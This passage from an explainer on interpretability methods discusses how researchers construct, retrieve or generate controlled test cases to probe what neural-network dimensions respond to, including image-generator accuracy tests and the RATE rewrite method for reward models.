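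Properties that affect the same pixels don't necessarily interact the way z_1 and z_2 do in f = z_1·z_2, but they are the first place to expect such interactions in a picture. Starting cases that combine these properties in unusual ways are therefore the most informative, but also the most likely to be generated incorrectly. These experiments used small models and simple images. A training set of billions of photographs will include many more combinations, but may not include the rare one that a researcher needs.

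### Cases that somebody has to compose

Many models have no generator attached. For example, a researcher might want to know what an internal dimension responds to in a hospital's network that predicts complications from patient records. The network can't generate records, so someone has to compose one before varying it. Ross and colleagues point out that such records also lack a standard visual form.

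The parts of a record also have to agree. If the researcher raises a blood test result for kidney function to an alarming level, a real patient with that result would probably also have related abnormalities, a diagnosis and different medication. Changing the test result alone therefore makes the patient unrealistic, but if the researcher changes the related details too, they can't tell which change affected the network. Written scenarios have the same problem, since making the defendant in a short story older may require changes to her job, her children and her reason for being out at night.

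Building the cases by hand gives the most control. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied units in GoogLeNet that seemed to respond to curves at particular angles. They drew artificial curves, varied the angle and the tightness of the bend, and recorded the activations. This let them know each picture's properties exactly and cover the combinations systematically. They also used photographs, because a unit that responds to a clean line on a plain background may also respond to other things in real scenes.

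This approach works when somebody already has a good idea of what the unit detects and can draw it. The researchers had to suspect that a unit detected curves before they could draw curves to test it. Hand-built sets also leave out whatever is hard to specify. Vemishetty and Arora replaced the dSprites hearts and ovals with triangles and circles, because a heart has many possible forms, and removed rotation because image-reading models can't output an exact angle. They kept the shapes away from the centre lines so that each clearly belonged to one quarter of the image. These choices suited their experiment, but the pictures would be useless for studying a dimension that controls rotation.

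Retrieval instead means finding real cases that match in everything except the property of interest. Every case is realistic because it happened. Ludwig and Mullainathan used this kind of matching for their second round of morphs. Matches become harder to find as the number of properties grows. If cases differ in twenty independent yes-or-no properties, each present half the time, a random case has a one in 524,288 chance of matching a given case on the nineteen properties other than the one of interest.

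A program can search for approximate matches using an encoder's latent numbers, but the errors that Montero and colleagues found would affect this search too. If the encoder gives a square on the right nearly the same numbers as an ellipse, the program will match them. The researcher would then attribute a difference in shape to whatever property was supposed to differ. People can see this mistake in simple shapes but would have more trouble noticing it in two long medical records.

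### Asking a model to write or edit the case

Language models and image generators can now produce cases on request, including combinations of features that no collection contains. A researcher can ask for the same scenario with an older defendant, or the same portrait lit from the left. However, the model may not make the requested change, or may change other things as well.

Vemishetty and Arora tested the first half of this with very simple pictures. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images, describe 9,216 pictures of a white square, circle or triangle on a black background. Five image generators then drew pictures from the descriptions, and GPT-4o identified the shape in each one and which quarter of the image it was in. GPT-4o was a fairly reliable judge, scoring 1.0 for shape and 0.95 for position on the original pictures.

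At the highest resolution, three versions of Stable Diffusion scored around 0.9 for shape but at most 0.41 for position. Janus Pro, a model that both reads and generates images, reached about 0.5. Guessing among four quarters would score about 0.25. When the researchers described the generated pictures and had the models draw them again, the scores fell further, by 9 to 28 points for position in the Stable Diffusion models. Small errors can therefore build up if someone makes each case in a series by editing the previous one. These generators date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may place shapes more accurately.

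The same experiment shows that reconstruction error, an automatic check of how well a model's pictures fit the original set, can mislead. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the lowest error of the Stable Diffusion models, but Vemishetty and Arora found that it often produced blank images. A small white shape covers few pixels, so an empty black picture can have a smaller error than a picture with a shape of the wrong size.

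Edits can also add things nobody requested, such as the police placards in *Physiognomy Revisited*. A researcher who compared those pictures with the originals would be studying the effect of the placards as well as the faces.

Text edits carry the same risk, though it is harder to see. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, studied how properties such as length affect reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. They asked a language model to rewrite replies with one property changed, but such rewrites also alter other things, for example by correcting typing errors. They therefore had the model rewrite each reply twice, changing the property and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

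Suppose a short, untidy reply scores 5. Making it longer adds 2 points, and the tidying that comes with any rewrite adds 1, so the long version scores 8. Comparing it with the original would make length seem to be worth 3 points. If the model then shortens the long version, the result is short but still tidy and scores 6. The difference between the two rewrites is 2 points, which is the correct value. The method depends on both rewrites making similar unwanted changes. If lengthening a reply always adds examples and shortening it always removes them, the comparison will still mix the effect of length with the effect of examples.

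The size of an edit is also hard to control. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. The models usually succeeded but changed much more than necessary. When told to make the smallest sufficient change, they tended to make edits too small to alter the prediction. A researcher who wants pairs of cases that differ as little as possible therefore can't rely on an instruction to keep the edit minimal, and has to run the edited case through the network to check that the edit was large enough.

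A more thorough check would have people or a separate model score both versions of every case on the properties that were supposed to stay fixed, without knowing which version is the original. For the older defendant, these properties might include her income, the seriousness of the offence and the tone of the writing. This catches unwanted changes only in the properties the researcher has listed, and an unnamed dimension may respond to something else.
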